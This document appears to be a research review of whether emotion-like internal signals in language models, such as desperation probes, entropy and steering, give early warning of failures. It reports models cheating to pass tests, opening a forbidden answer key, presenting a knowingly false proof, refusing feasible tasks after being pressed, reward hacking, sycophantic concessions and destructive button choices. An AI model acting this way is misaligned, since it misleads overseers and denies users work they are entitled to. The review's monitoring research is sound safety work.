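In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to their default while helping with code or writing. They drifted away when users disclosed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, and Lu and colleagues concluded from this that the model's previous position mattered less. This drift, too, looks more like a response to the current text than a state that accumulates.

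Position on the axis also partly predicted harmful compliance. The researchers had the model play a role and answer an unrelated question, then asked it for something harmful. The first reply's position correlated with the rate of harmful second replies at 0.39 to 0.52, or 15% to 27% of the variation. But the role itself could explain much of this. The model gave harmful answers more often when playing a demon than when playing an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the default. An operator who can read the role instruction might not need to measure the position on the axis.

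Lu and colleagues then limited the drift directly. Whenever the activations h fell below a threshold τ along the axis v, they moved them back up to it:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

Limiting drift in a model's activations cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60%, without an overall loss on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. The threshold was set within the range that the model's activations normally cover, which makes the result more relevant to ordinary use than an experiment that pushes a model far outside that range. However, because the experiment used role-play attacks, it doesn't show what limiting drift would do for a model whose work a user keeps rejecting.

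### From steering to prediction

A steering experiment shows what happens when a state reaches a chosen strength. That state is useful for forecasting only if it also varies enough between real sessions to change the risk of failure.

In the button experiment, the effect of steering depended heavily on the dose. Without steering, the model chose 5% of the time to delete its own weights rather than do nothing. Half the dose raised this to 15%, the largest change it produced on any button, and the full dose raised it to 75%. At one and a half times the full dose, the model's choices depended on which button came first. If real pressure never takes a model beyond the half-dose level, sessions with high and low readings could fail at almost the same rate.

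Tagliabue and colleagues tested this with 140 conversations in which the user gaslights, insults or dismisses the model. These conversations raised the pain reading, but without steering, the model never pressed the button that deletes the user's photos in 560 choices. Even if each conversation counts as only one observation, the true rate is probably below about 2%. Deleting someone's photos for no reason is extreme, so weaker states might still affect milder failures.

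There is some sign in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that emotion-like representations could give early warning of degraded decisions. In an unsteered coding task, the "desperate" reading rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat had passed the tests. But the number of failed attempts was also rising, and an operator can count those in the log. A single example also can't establish a false-alarm rate, which would require knowing how often the reading rises and the model then continues honestly.

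Jhaveri and colleagues found the opposite combination in Gemma 3 27B. Natural readings predicted rule-breaking, but steering towards desperation didn't increase it. The misbehaviour rate fell from 45.0% to 41.1%, and steering in a random direction changed it by about the same amount. They call this weak evidence against a causal role because their steering was small. So whether strengthening a state causes failures and whether its natural readings predict them in real sessions are separate questions.

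A better test would measure how far real rejections move the reading of an emotion-like representation, steer a calm session by the same amount, and compare the decisions made in the two cases. It would also need newer models, since the steering results here come mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and open models with at most 72 billion parameters.

### Whether calm training removes the state or hides it

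In Soligo and colleagues' experiment, training removed almost all the frustration from Gemma's text, but it may not have changed whatever underlying state the text reflected.

Several findings show that a model's words don't always match its internal state. The desperation-steered Claude's reasoning, for example, was composed. In an experiment by Berg and Kaiser, OLMo-2-32B could use a tool to remove steering. It did so on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 7% for random directions and 4% to 5% for positive ones. On one of those turns it also wrote, "As an AI, I do not have personal experiences". In Soligo and colleagues' rejection tests, even the most frustrated replies from an OLMo model were almost entirely technical.

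Training can easily change what models write about themselves. Qwen 2.5 32B denied having feelings in all eight replies to questions about its state before fine-tuning, and in none afterwards. But assistant training doesn't erase the pain direction, which is about as clear in models that have had this training as in those that haven't. Anthropic warns that teaching models to suppress emotional expression may teach them to mask their internal states, but this is a concern rather than a result of its experiments.

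However, there is evidence that training can change the readings themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5's later training strengthened readings such as "gloomy" and "reflective" and weakened intense ones such as "exasperated".

The most direct test comes from Jhaveri and colleagues. A calmer model writes calmer replies and then rereads them, which could lower its readings even if it would react just as strongly to a distressed conversation. They therefore gave the original Gemma and five retrained versions exactly the same conversations, which the original model had written under seven rejections. The retrained versions differed from the original as follows:

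| Training | Frustration probe (standard deviations) | Judged frustration (0–10 scale) | Misbehaviour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own correct solutions and error reviews, calm tone | −0.42 | −1.47 | −18.5 |
| The same, neutral tone | −0.31 | −0.68 | −16.3 |
| Its own correct solutions only, calm tone | −0.32 | −0.77 | −11.7 |
| A joyful character | −0.66 | −2.02 | −29.2 |
| Documents that present failure in a better light | −1.07 | −1.19 | −39.1 |

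Every retrained version had lower probe readings for frustration, sounded less frustrated and misbehaved less, so the training changed more than the wording. It may not have removed the whole state, because rejection had raised the original model's frustration reading by about 1.2 standard deviations, and the reading was only 0.3 to 0.4 lower in the first three versions. A probe built on the original model may also be less accurate on a retrained one.

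Most of the improvement was not specific to rejection, since the retrained versions also misbehaved less after neutral conversations. The first three did not clearly reduce the extra misbehaviour that rejection causes. Only the joyful character and the documents about failure clearly reduced it, by 12.5 and 18.7 points respectively, but both made Gemma worse at correcting errors. The joyful version caught 24.5% of planted errors, compared with 40.5% for the original.

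## Direct tests of whether the signs come before the failure

A direct test has to record the sign, then give the model a decision it can get wrong, and then check whether including the sign improves on predictions made from the number of turns and rejections alone. Jhaveri and colleagues' study of Gemma 3 27B comes closest to this for emotion-like signs. Other researchers have looked for warnings in the quality of a model's reasoning, its uncertainty and other internal signals.

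### Rejection and rule-breaking in Gemma

Jhaveri and colleagues wrote 72 new scenarios and ran each three times. Gemma received zero to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then had a chance to misbehave by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, opening a forbidden answer key, agreeing with a false claim or quitting.

Gemma misbehaved on 49.2% of its opportunities after seven neutral replies and on 64.7% after seven rejections, an increase of 15.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 20). Almost all of the increase came from Gemma opening the answer key, which it did 38 percentage points more often. But after seven rejections, Gemma also has evidence that ordinary attempts aren't working, which makes the key more useful, so this kind of rule-breaking could rise without any state resembling frustration.

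The probes for frustration and desperation, read on the reply just before each opportunity, both predicted misbehaviour. With the number of rejections held fixed, the relationship for either probe was

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + 0.27z,

where p is the probability of misbehaviour, z is the reading in standard deviations, and a collects everything else in the analysis. A reading one standard deviation higher takes a 49% risk to about 56%, and two standard deviations take it to about 62%.

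That association is too weak to pick out individual failures. If the readings follow a bell curve, a session in which Gemma misbehaves has a higher reading than one in which it doesn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The readings also leave much of the effect of rejection unexplained. Seven rejections raised the frustration reading by 1.2 standard deviations and the desperation reading by 1.4. Even if the whole association were causal, either reading alone would account for only 8 to 10 points of the 15.5-point increase.

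Ratings of how frustrated Gemma's replies sounded did not predict misbehaviour, but other clues in the text might predict it better, such as Gemma's statement that it had exhausted all logical approaches.

The positive result for the probes has weaknesses too. Jhaveri and colleagues added the controls for setting and model while analysing the data, and did not adjust for how long the neutral conversations ran. Differences between scenarios could also produce the association. If a puzzle both raises the desperation reading and makes Gemma more likely to open the key, the reading will predict misbehaviour across puzzles without showing which attempts at a given puzzle will go wrong. Comparing the three runs within each scenario would be one way to check this.

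### Three tests for an underlying state

Jhaveri and colleagues propose three tests of whether a welfare-like state is more than a way of writing: convergence, projection and identical histories.

Convergence means that different measures of the state move together. Four rejections of ordinary requests raised judged frustration from 0.3 to 4.6 out of 10, compared with a neutral conversation, and seven rejections on impossible puzzles raised it from 3.1 to 5.8. Every measure moved towards distress, but they didn't always move together. The frustration probe showed no significant change on the puzzles, and self-reported negative mood stayed high after a neutral turn that had brought judged frustration down to almost nothing. The researchers call this a partial pass and suggest that they are measuring a family of related states.

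To pass the projection test, the state must predict behaviour outside the situation that produced it. The paper rates the rule-breaking result as another partial pass, although the rule-breaking also followed rejections. Arithmetic was a clear failure, because Gemma was as good at repairing an error inserted into a worked solution after rejections as before. Steering towards desperation also did not reproduce the rise in rule-breaking.

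All five retrained versions of Gemma passed the third test, the comparison on identical histories. In the published figures for these versions, the fall in misbehaviour has a correlation of 0.98 with the fall in the internal frustration reading and 0.50 with the fall in frustration judged from tone. Five versions is a very small sample, and heavier training may have lowered readings and misbehaviour separately. Differences between versions also don't show whether one session with the same model is riskier than another.

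These results all come from one model, and the judges that labelled misbehaviour were checked only against a stronger model, not against people. The results also have less independent support than the paper's survey of earlier work suggests. The survey says Soligo and colleagues showed that distress worsened Gemma's task performance, but their rejection experiments did not measure it.

### Accuracy that collapses quietly

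A model can also fail while its replies still look orderly. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested whether the quality of a model's reasoning predicts errors before they occur. The study used cooperative simulated users and did not measure emotion, so it applies to long conversations in general and only indirectly to pressure.

The first of its two experiments used 48 arithmetic problems from Laban and colleagues' sharded set. Three models saw either the whole conversation or only the user's messages. When the context included the model's own earlier replies, the success rate fell from 90% to 69% for GPT-4o mini and from 35% to 6% for Mistral 7B. Llama 4 Scout's fell from 96% to 85%, which was not statistically significant.

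Before the final turn, Şenol measured three qualities that don't require an answer key:

- consistency, or how often repeated samples of a reply give the same answer
- coherence, or how rarely one step of the reasoning contradicts the next
- stability, or how similar the repeated samples are in wording

None of the three signs predicted which problems a model would get wrong once the analysis adjusted for the model, the turn, the information revealed and the context length. All three correlations were within 0.05 of zero. But consistency was measurable on only 29 problems, so the analysis could have missed a small association.

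The second experiment ran for 100 turns. The user reported events that changed a budget, an inventory, a laboratory protocol or a project schedule, and asked a question at every turn. In one example, the user said that warehouse B had received 40 crates, then asked how many it held. A program calculated the correct answers. In the control condition, the model saw only the latest message and the program's correct summary of the current state.

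| Model | Turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Turns 21–100 with the correct summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Harder questions don't explain the collapse. In conversations where the questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the summary. But the summary shortened the context, removed the model's earlier mistakes and supplied the correct state, so it's unclear which of these mattered most.

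GPT-4o mini, the only model for which Şenol had all three measures, showed little sign of trouble as its accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. Stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and coherence slipped by just 0.07, to 0.47. Consistency lost more, going from 0.79 to 0.64, though most of that loss came after accuracy had already dropped. Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose while accuracy halved. A model that starts from the wrong number of crates can reason coherently to the same wrong answer every time, so these measures need not fall when accuracy does.

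No signal met Şenol's strict standard for an early warning. The signal had to trigger an alarm before accuracy did, stay within its false-alarm rate in conversations where the difficulty never changed, and do both in more than one model. To remove the general collapse, Şenol also looked for warnings in the conversations with correct summaries, where only the difficulty of the questions changed. An alarm based on coherence fired in 11 of 18 such conversations with Llama 3 70B, but also in 6 of the 12 where the difficulty stayed the same.

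Stronger models than these are available. A newer one, Gemma 4 31B, did too well on the hardest questions to be included, so the experiment doesn't show whether current models collapse in the same way.

### How large a drop one conversation can reveal

Part of the problem is statistical. Suppose a monitor could see whether every answer was right, and averaged the last W answers from each of m conversations. If accuracy falls from p₀ to p₁ = p₀ − δ, Şenol shows that the monitor can reliably detect the fall only if

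δ ≥ (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √(mW), with σᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

Here α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm, β is the desired probability of detecting a real fall, and z_q is the point below which a standard normal variable lies with probability q. The formula adds two margins. The alarm threshold must be far enough below the old accuracy that random variation rarely sets off the alarm, and the new accuracy must be far enough below the threshold that random variation rarely prevents the alarm. Both margins are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers.

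If accuracy starts at 80% and is measured over a window of 20 answers, a single check with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection can detect a drop of at least 24 percentage points in one conversation, 10 across six conversations and 5 across eighteen. It would therefore often miss a fall from 80% to 60% in a single conversation. A monitor that checks at every turn from 34 to 100 has 67 chances to raise a false alarm, so the smallest drop it can detect rises to 38 points in one conversation and 9 across eighteen.

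The formula helps explain how Gemma's readings can be statistically related to misbehaviour over many sessions and still be of little use in any one of them. It doesn't account for the quality measures' poor results, because the collapse with the full history was about 0.5, well above these limits. Those measures had difficulty because accuracy began to fall almost immediately, which left no healthy stretch to compare with.

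### The claim of one level's notice

*When Models Break Under Pressure*, a project on Llama 3.1 8B, makes the boldest claim of advance warning. It trains probes for four "pathological" states:

| State | What the probe is meant to capture |
|---|---|
| Anxiety | Uncertainty under conflicting signals |
| Avoidance | Refusal-related activity on harmless requests |
| Helplessness | Lower confidence in facts when a user pushes back |
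| Rumination | Attention patterns that repeat across the text |

The model then faces five levels of pressure, labelled benign, leading, disagreement, emotional and adversarial. The project reports that the readings jump one level before the model's behaviour fails. It also reports that activation patching (replacing activations from one run with those from another) confirms that the states cause the failures.

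The order of the levels could explain this more simply. If most failures happen at the adversarial level, readings from a probe that only responds to emotional language will always rise one level earlier. A better test would compare runs at the same level to see whether those with higher readings fail more often at the next one. The helplessness probe has a further problem, because losing confidence in a fact when a user disagrees is already close to a false concession.

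The project's published summary gives no detection rates or false-alarm rates, and no one seems to have independently replicated its findings. Its claim is worth testing, but so far it is weak evidence against Şenol's negative result or the weak relationship in Gemma.

### Uncertainty before and during a task

For false concessions, a model's uncertainty is a more promising sign, because researchers can measure it before the user applies any pressure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions 50 or 100 times each and calculated the entropy of the answers,

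H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of samples that chose answer a. Entropy is 0 when every sample agrees and 1 when the samples split evenly between two answers. The researchers then suggested a different, incorrect option and recorded how often the model switched to it.

On average, models switched answers on 10% to 29% of the questions where their samples had all agreed, depending on the subject, and on 30% to 40% of those where they had not. The increase varied greatly by model and subject. In economics, Llama 3.3 70B's switching rate rose from 7% to 77%, and GPT-5.4's from 5.5% to 21.9%. In medical diagnosis, GPT-5.4's rate rose by only 1.4 percentage points.

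An alarm based on uncertainty would still miss many concessions. Gemma 3 27B's samples disagreed on so few of the economics questions that roughly nine in ten of its switches came on questions where they had all agreed. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models after replaying about 760,000 exchanges with eleven frontier models. Pushback had a several times larger effect near the point where a model was undecided, but questions on which it was certain still contributed about half of the total effect where that effect was greatest.

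This kind of uncertainty is also distinct from strain because it reflects how secure an answer is in a fresh context. It can identify a question on which a model is vulnerable, but not a model that a long session has made more vulnerable.

In *Last Step Matters* (2026), Li, Yu and colleagues had five open models state their confidence at every step of long web-research tasks. They measured how well uncertainty predicted failure using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Confidence at the last step scored 0.85. Halfway through, no measure of uncertainty exceeded 0.60, and the models' average stated confidence was 77%, although only 31% of the runs succeeded.

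Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, agents abandoned a line of search at least once in 87% of runs, so a low confidence score halfway through often applied to an idea that the agent later dropped. Agents changed direction less often in a set of command-line coding tasks, where early actions alter files and constrain later ones. There, confidence halfway through predicted failure better, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) found a similar limit using data from completed runs of app-based tasks, where a classifier that combined 14 measures of uncertainty reached an AUROC of at most 0.73.

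Some signals appear within a few tokens of a reasoning failure. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities spikes where reasoning first goes wrong, so this signal coincides with the error. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) reports that a related signal, the entropy of the model's attention, rises two to four tokens before Llama 3 70B's reasoning collapses. Software that controls each token could use that lead, but it is too short for a person watching the session to act on.

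Some evidence suggests that entropy is also useful from one turn to the next. In *ERGO*, Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025) restarted sharded conversations from a rewritten prompt whenever the average entropy of a reply jumped. On tool-call tasks, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for restarts at fixed intervals and 4.5 for random ones, and it needed fewer restarts than either, so entropy gave some information about when to restart. But each comparison used only 50 questions, and the threshold for Llama was low enough that about a third of the turns used to set it would have triggered a restart. *ERGO* reports no false-alarm rate. A reply's entropy is known only after the model has written the reply, so some restarts may have corrected errors rather than prevented them.

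### Hard tasks and failing runs

Almost any signal can score misleadingly well at predicting failure, because the score can come from separating hard tasks from easy ones rather than from identifying which attempts will fail. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts at one task and one of ten at another. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk has an AUROC of 0.90 over the twenty attempts. Among attempts at the same task, its AUROC is 0.50, which is no better than chance.

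In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) tested failure predictors on large collections of repeated agent runs. On about 80,000 coding runs, a predictor that knew only how often each model failed each task scored 0.945 overall. When they compared runs of the same task by the same model, a predictor that read the agent's actions scored only 0.517 after two turns, 0.543 after five, and 0.653 after twenty among runs that lasted that long. In another collection of 67,000 runs, the predictor that read actions stayed at chance from the second turn to the twentieth.

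Early in a run, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' probes of the model's activations predicted failure about as poorly as the other monitors they tested. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) concludes, however, that internal activations predict an agent's failure before its behaviour becomes comparably informative. The two results are compatible if the activations mainly reflect how hard the task is.

The same concern applies to the 0.85 that Li and colleagues report for final confidence, because their comparison mixes runs of different questions. It also applies to the Gemma probes, because some scenarios may be more likely to produce both high readings and misbehaviour even when the number of rejections is held fixed. Still, the 58% that the Gemma result implies is no worse than the early scores for agents, so it isn't unusually weak for this field.

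### Loops that a probe can anticipate

Some failures are preceded by measurable signs. A language model sometimes repeats the same passage until it runs out of space. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, marked the first token of each loop and trained probes to raise an alarm before it. They set the alarm threshold on separate data so that about 5% of normal responses would trigger it. The table compares the results of probes that read the model's own activations with those expected from randomly timed alarms.

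| Model | First alarm before the loop | Random alarms before the loop | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The percentages cover only loops that triggered an alarm at some point, which for the probes was nearly all loops. Most alarms on Apertus and Llama came early enough to stop the response before the loop, but those on Mistral usually came too late. Llama's alarms also tended to come later on prompts from sources that De Negri and colleagues had left out of training, where only 20% came before the loop.

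The usual measure of success, how well a probe identifies which whole responses contain a loop, would have hidden these differences. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.99 on that measure, but so did a rule that flagged a response only when it reached its maximum length, by which time the loop had filled the rest of the response.

The experiment comes closest to a full test of early warning because it marks the start of failure, fixes the false-alarm rate and covers three models. But its probes test for approaching repetition rather than frustration or desperation. An agent repeating a failed tool call may also be doing something quite different from a model repeating a paragraph.

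### Why the results differ

The studies measure different signs of strain, and some of these signs can be opposites. Khalid and colleagues treat a jump in entropy as a sign of confusion. In De Negri and colleagues' experiment, unusually low entropy indicated a loop, because a repeated passage is easy to predict. In Şenol's study, replies grew more alike as accuracy fell. A monitor that treated every rise in uncertainty as danger and every fall as recovery would wrongly classify the last two cases as recovery.

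Even readings of the same emotion don't have a fixed relationship with behaviour. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) tested interventions after a model had begun to fail, reading eight emotion probes over the next ten steps. Relational content changed most of the readings in much the same way with or without a first-person voice, but the change led to different behaviour only when that voice was used. A lower desperation reading after an intervention therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions.

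The kind of failure matters as much. Repeated rejection made Gemma more likely to open a forbidden file but no worse at arithmetic. A history of failed attempts is relevant to whether the model keeps working within the rules, but much less so to whether it can spot a wrong number in someone else's solution. In Şenol's conversations, the model did need an accurate record of everything that had happened, and measures of a reply's coherence can't detect errors in that record.

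Models also differ enough that a threshold set on one may not work on another. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) analysed 36,951 turns in which nine models faced adversarial follow-up questions, and estimated the risk of failure at each turn from how far the conversation had drifted. Its predictions were best when the effect of drift could vary by model. Gemma 3 27B may be a poor guide to other models, whether or not it shows a link between strain and decisions, because it expresses far more frustration than most, yet hidden positive or negative states had no robust effect on its choices in Berg and Kaiser's tests.

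## Observations from training runs and deployed systems

Developers and users have also recorded signs of strain outside controlled experiments, in training runs and everyday use. These records show what tends to trigger the signs in working models. They are much less useful for judging whether the signs predict degraded decisions, because most describe a session that somebody found striking and omit the ordinary sessions needed for comparison.

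### Two impossible tasks

The most detailed cases involve Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. In the model's April 2026 system card, Anthropic tracks emotion vectors, a kind of internal reading it had studied in Claude Sonnet 4.5, across two long transcripts. In both, the pressure came from the task rather than from a hostile user.

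In the first, the model had to prove an algebraic inequality that can't be proved as stated. It soon noticed that the problem was underspecified but tried anyway. The "desperate" reading climbed through the failed attempts and stayed high while the model claimed to give up and then carried on. The reading dropped when the model settled on a trivial case by setting the free variables to zero. The model reworked this shortcut 56 times, and the reading spiked again when the model briefly doubted whether it would work. Towards the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose, and the model confidently presented an incorrect proof.

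An alarm set on desperation would have fired before the model took the shortcut. By the time the model delivered the false proof, the desperation reading had fallen, and an operator might have mistaken the drop for a recovery. Jhaveri and colleagues argue that positive states also carry risks, such as sycophancy and excessive compliance, and a monitor that tracks only distress would miss those too. A single run can't show that the earlier desperation made the proof worse, because the problem has no correct proof and a fresh attempt might have ended the same way.

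In the second transcript, the question was simple, but the command-line tool that the model needed returned no output. The model tried 847 times. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, as the first dozen commands failed, while the "desperate" reading rose gradually and then fluctuated. The model's workarounds became stranger, including writing the output into filenames and sending it through internet address lookups. It also left code comments such as "# This is getting desperate". Near the end, the "sorry" reading rose as the model repeatedly drafted an apology for being unable to answer.

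An apology was the right result, since the model had no way to get the answer. Desperation rose in both transcripts, but the first ended in a false claim and the second in an honest admission. The problem in the second was that the agent made more than 800 futile attempts. Stopping it when frustration peaked would have prevented most of them, but so would a rule to stop after a dozen empty results, which needs no access to the model's activations. Restarting the agent would not have helped, because the tool would still have been broken.

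The timing in these transcripts is also approximate because the published curves average the readings over 500 tokens in the first case and 2,000 in the second. This makes the order of events close together harder to determine.

Anthropic adds that high readings sometimes came before reward hacking, but doesn't report how often they rose without reward hacking following. Signs of negative emotion also sometimes helped its staff find and fix badly framed training tasks. For that purpose, a warning is correct whenever the task is faulty, even if the model then behaves well.

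### Answer thrashing

During training, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both showed a failure that Anthropic calls answer thrashing. The model intends to write one word or number but writes another. It notices the mistake, tries again and repeats it, sometimes expressing anger or distress. Anthropic previously attributed this to training tasks with wrongly labelled answers. It now thinks memorised sequences can cause the problem more broadly, because the model also thrashed over things like variable names in code.

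Thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's, and Anthropic doesn't expect to see it at an appreciable rate in real use. In most cases the model recovered and completed its task or gave the correct answer. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty result, such as a list with no items.

Averaged over 40 examples, the internal readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" spiked when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing and returned to normal when it recovered. The readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" showed the opposite pattern. Both sets of readings changed at the first error, too late to predict it.

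Strain readings during thrashing could predict how an episode ends, since some episodes end in recovery and others in an empty answer. An average over 40 examples can't show whether they do. Anthropic would have to compare early readings from the episodes that recovered with early readings from those that failed. So far, thrashing is the best-documented case of a model showing strong signs of strain and then usually getting the answer right.

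### How often Claude sounds distressed

Anthropic also had language models classify the apparent emotion in large samples of sessions, which gives the rates that individual transcripts can't.

| Setting | Negative emotion | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview in training | 3.6% of environments | Repeated failure; reasoning that goes in circles |
| Mythos Preview in use | 1–2% of cases | Failed tasks, most often with criticism from the user |
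| Other Claude models on Claude.ai | 1.7% of conversations | Failed tasks together with criticism (97% of these conversations) |

Strongly negative emotion was far rarer, appearing in 0.01% of cases or less for Mythos Preview. In training, most of these cases were failures of reasoning such as thrashing.

In these conversations, the model had typically failed and the user had complained before the distress appeared, so the 97% does not prove that distress predicts failure. An operator who can already see the failed task and the complaint learns nothing more about the failure from the distress. Anthropic doesn't report whether the model's next attempt was worse than it would have been without the distress.

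Users were strongly abusive in only 8.6% of the negative conversations on Claude.ai, and some of these conversations also involved failed tasks. Attempted jailbreaks accounted for 1.5% of the negative conversations. This share doesn't measure how often jailbreak attempts distress a model, because it leaves out the attempts in which the model stayed calm.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in the kinds of conversation that had produced negative emotion in other Claude models, with Claude Opus 4.6 playing the user in 30 conversations of each kind. Mythos Preview generally showed no strong distress. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, by contrast, began with an ordinary apology when a user kept criticising a mistake, then became more distressed with every turn. Models released after Opus 4.1 mostly don't do this. Thirty conversations are too few to rule out rare outbursts, since a true rate of almost 10% could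 still produce 30 without one. Even so, the change between generations is large enough to make an alarm tuned on Opus 4 nearly useless on its successors.

### Failures in a calm voice

Anthropic's classifiers entirely missed one kind of failure, in which Mythos Preview gave up on a task. Several internal users reported the model claiming that the work was too difficult and that it did not wish to continue. It kept refusing even after several exchanges. Anthropic received enough of these reports to suspect they were not isolated incidents.

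Some of the tasks may have been too hard, in which case stopping was reasonable, but the other refusals were needless. Anthropic learned of them only because people complained, so nobody knows how many similar refusals went unreported. A monitor that flagged statements of giving up, rather than emotion, would probably have caught them.

The choice of sign also matters. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview 450 questions about its own circumstances, the internal readings correlated only modestly with a judge model's ratings of the emotion in the replies (0.46 for how positive or negative the emotion was and 0.18 for calm). Where the readings were negative but the judge's ratings were not, the model was mostly describing an emotion rather than expressing one. In those cases the readings seem to have reflected the topic, so they would raise false alarms rather than reveal hidden distress.

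*Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on a controlled study of 120 agent runs in which difficulties accumulated in three stages. The agents rated their workload on NASA-TLX, a questionnaire designed for people, and the average rose from 29.4 under light difficulty to 65.9 under heavy difficulty. Language suggesting that the agent was under strain appeared in only 7 of 720 written responses. All seven were internal assessments from the middle stage, and none was in the action plans that the agents wrote for others to read. An operator who relied on emotional language would therefore have seen almost no sign of strain, though the higher workload scores may only reflect the agents' correct understanding that the task had become harder.

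Agents wrote about their limits more often than they produced outbursts. At the heaviest stage, 62 of 120 internal assessments mentioned a limit, compared with 34 of 120 public plans. These plain statements may be more useful to an operator than outbursts because they are common enough to test against results.

### Gemini's outbursts in 2025

The best-known public examples come from Google's Gemini. Business Insider's *Google says it's working on a fix for Gemini's self-loathing* (2025) describes two sessions. In June, a user posted screenshots in which Gemini wrote "I quit" and called the code and the test cursed. In July, another user posted a session in which Gemini predicted its own mental breakdown, then called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and eventually all possible and impossible universes.

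Published accounts of the first session differ on what Gemini did. *Self-loathing AI* (Cook, 2025) reproduces the text of the screenshot, which includes "I am deleting the entire project" and a promise to delete every file Gemini had created. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* reports that Gemini then deleted the files. The quoted text shows only a stated intention, and a chatbot can announce an action without taking it.

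If the deletion did happen, this is the clearest apparent warning among the public cases, because the outburst came before a harmful decision. But the warning came from the agent's stated plan to delete the project, and an agent that announced the same plan calmly would have been just as dangerous. A harness that asks for confirmation before any deletion would have stopped both agents.

The July session is harder to interpret as a warning because the outburst was part of the failure. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* reports that Gemini began with some confidence that it could fix a coding bug, but after repeated failures it wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times instead of continuing to work on the bug.

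Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called the behaviour an "annoying infinite looping bug" on 7 August 2025 and said the company was working on a fix. A looping bug fits the 86 repetitions, which resemble the loops that De Negri and colleagues' probes could sometimes predict. It fits the earlier part of the session less well, because each sentence there went further than the one before. Soligo and colleagues later produced a similar escalation in Google's Gemma by rejecting its answers, so a looping bug is probably not the full explanation.

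Windows Central's *Google Gemini calls itself a disgrace to coders* quotes a Google DeepMind spokesperson as saying that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that updates to address it had already shipped. The figure doesn't show how often Gemini criticised itself and then solved the problem.

### Accounts from other developers

Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 comes closer to linking a sign of strain with bad decisions. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon, low health in its team could set off what Google's researchers called "panic", in which the model kept repeating that it had to heal the team or escape. They noted that its reasoning seemed to get worse during these episodes. For example, it stopped using a tool that found routes through the game.

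The researchers saw the model's decisions, and not just its tone, get worse during panic more than once. However, they judged the decline by eye, and low health both prompts the panic and makes the game harder. Researchers could easily separate the effects of panic and difficulty by saving the game at the moment of panic, giving the same position to the model in a fresh context, and checking whether it uses the route-finding tool.

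METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, has also seen emotional language in agents' work. In their survey of evidence, Jhaveri and colleagues class METR's 2026 observations from agentic tasks as natural but "words only", and list the effect on behaviour as "None shown". These observations therefore don't support the idea that emotional language predicts worse work, though "None shown" doesn't mean that a test looked for an effect and found none.

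Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes apparent distress in a setting closer to adversarial pressure, when users persisted with harmful requests. Here the distress tended to accompany refusals, which are the decisions Anthropic wanted. An alarm triggered by distress would often have fired while the model was holding firm. It might still have been useful if distressed refusals were more likely to give way on the next attempt than calm ones, but that would require following each conversation to its end and counting both kinds. (Anthropic later gave the model a way to end such conversations.)

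In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. In its example, the model correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that violates the safeguards. This developer's account of unsafe compliance in real use matters more to an operator than any outburst. But OpenAI gave no rates, and the only warning sign it identified was the number of messages. It didn't mention the model sounding strained beforehand.

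Long conversations don't always produce visible strain. An external psychiatrist spent about 20 hours talking with an early version of Mythos Preview, in blocks of four to six hours, each within a single context. Anthropic reports that the model regulated its emotions better as the sessions progressed. This is one clinician's impression of conversations about the model itself, and the quality of the model's decisions was not measured.

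### What published transcripts leave out

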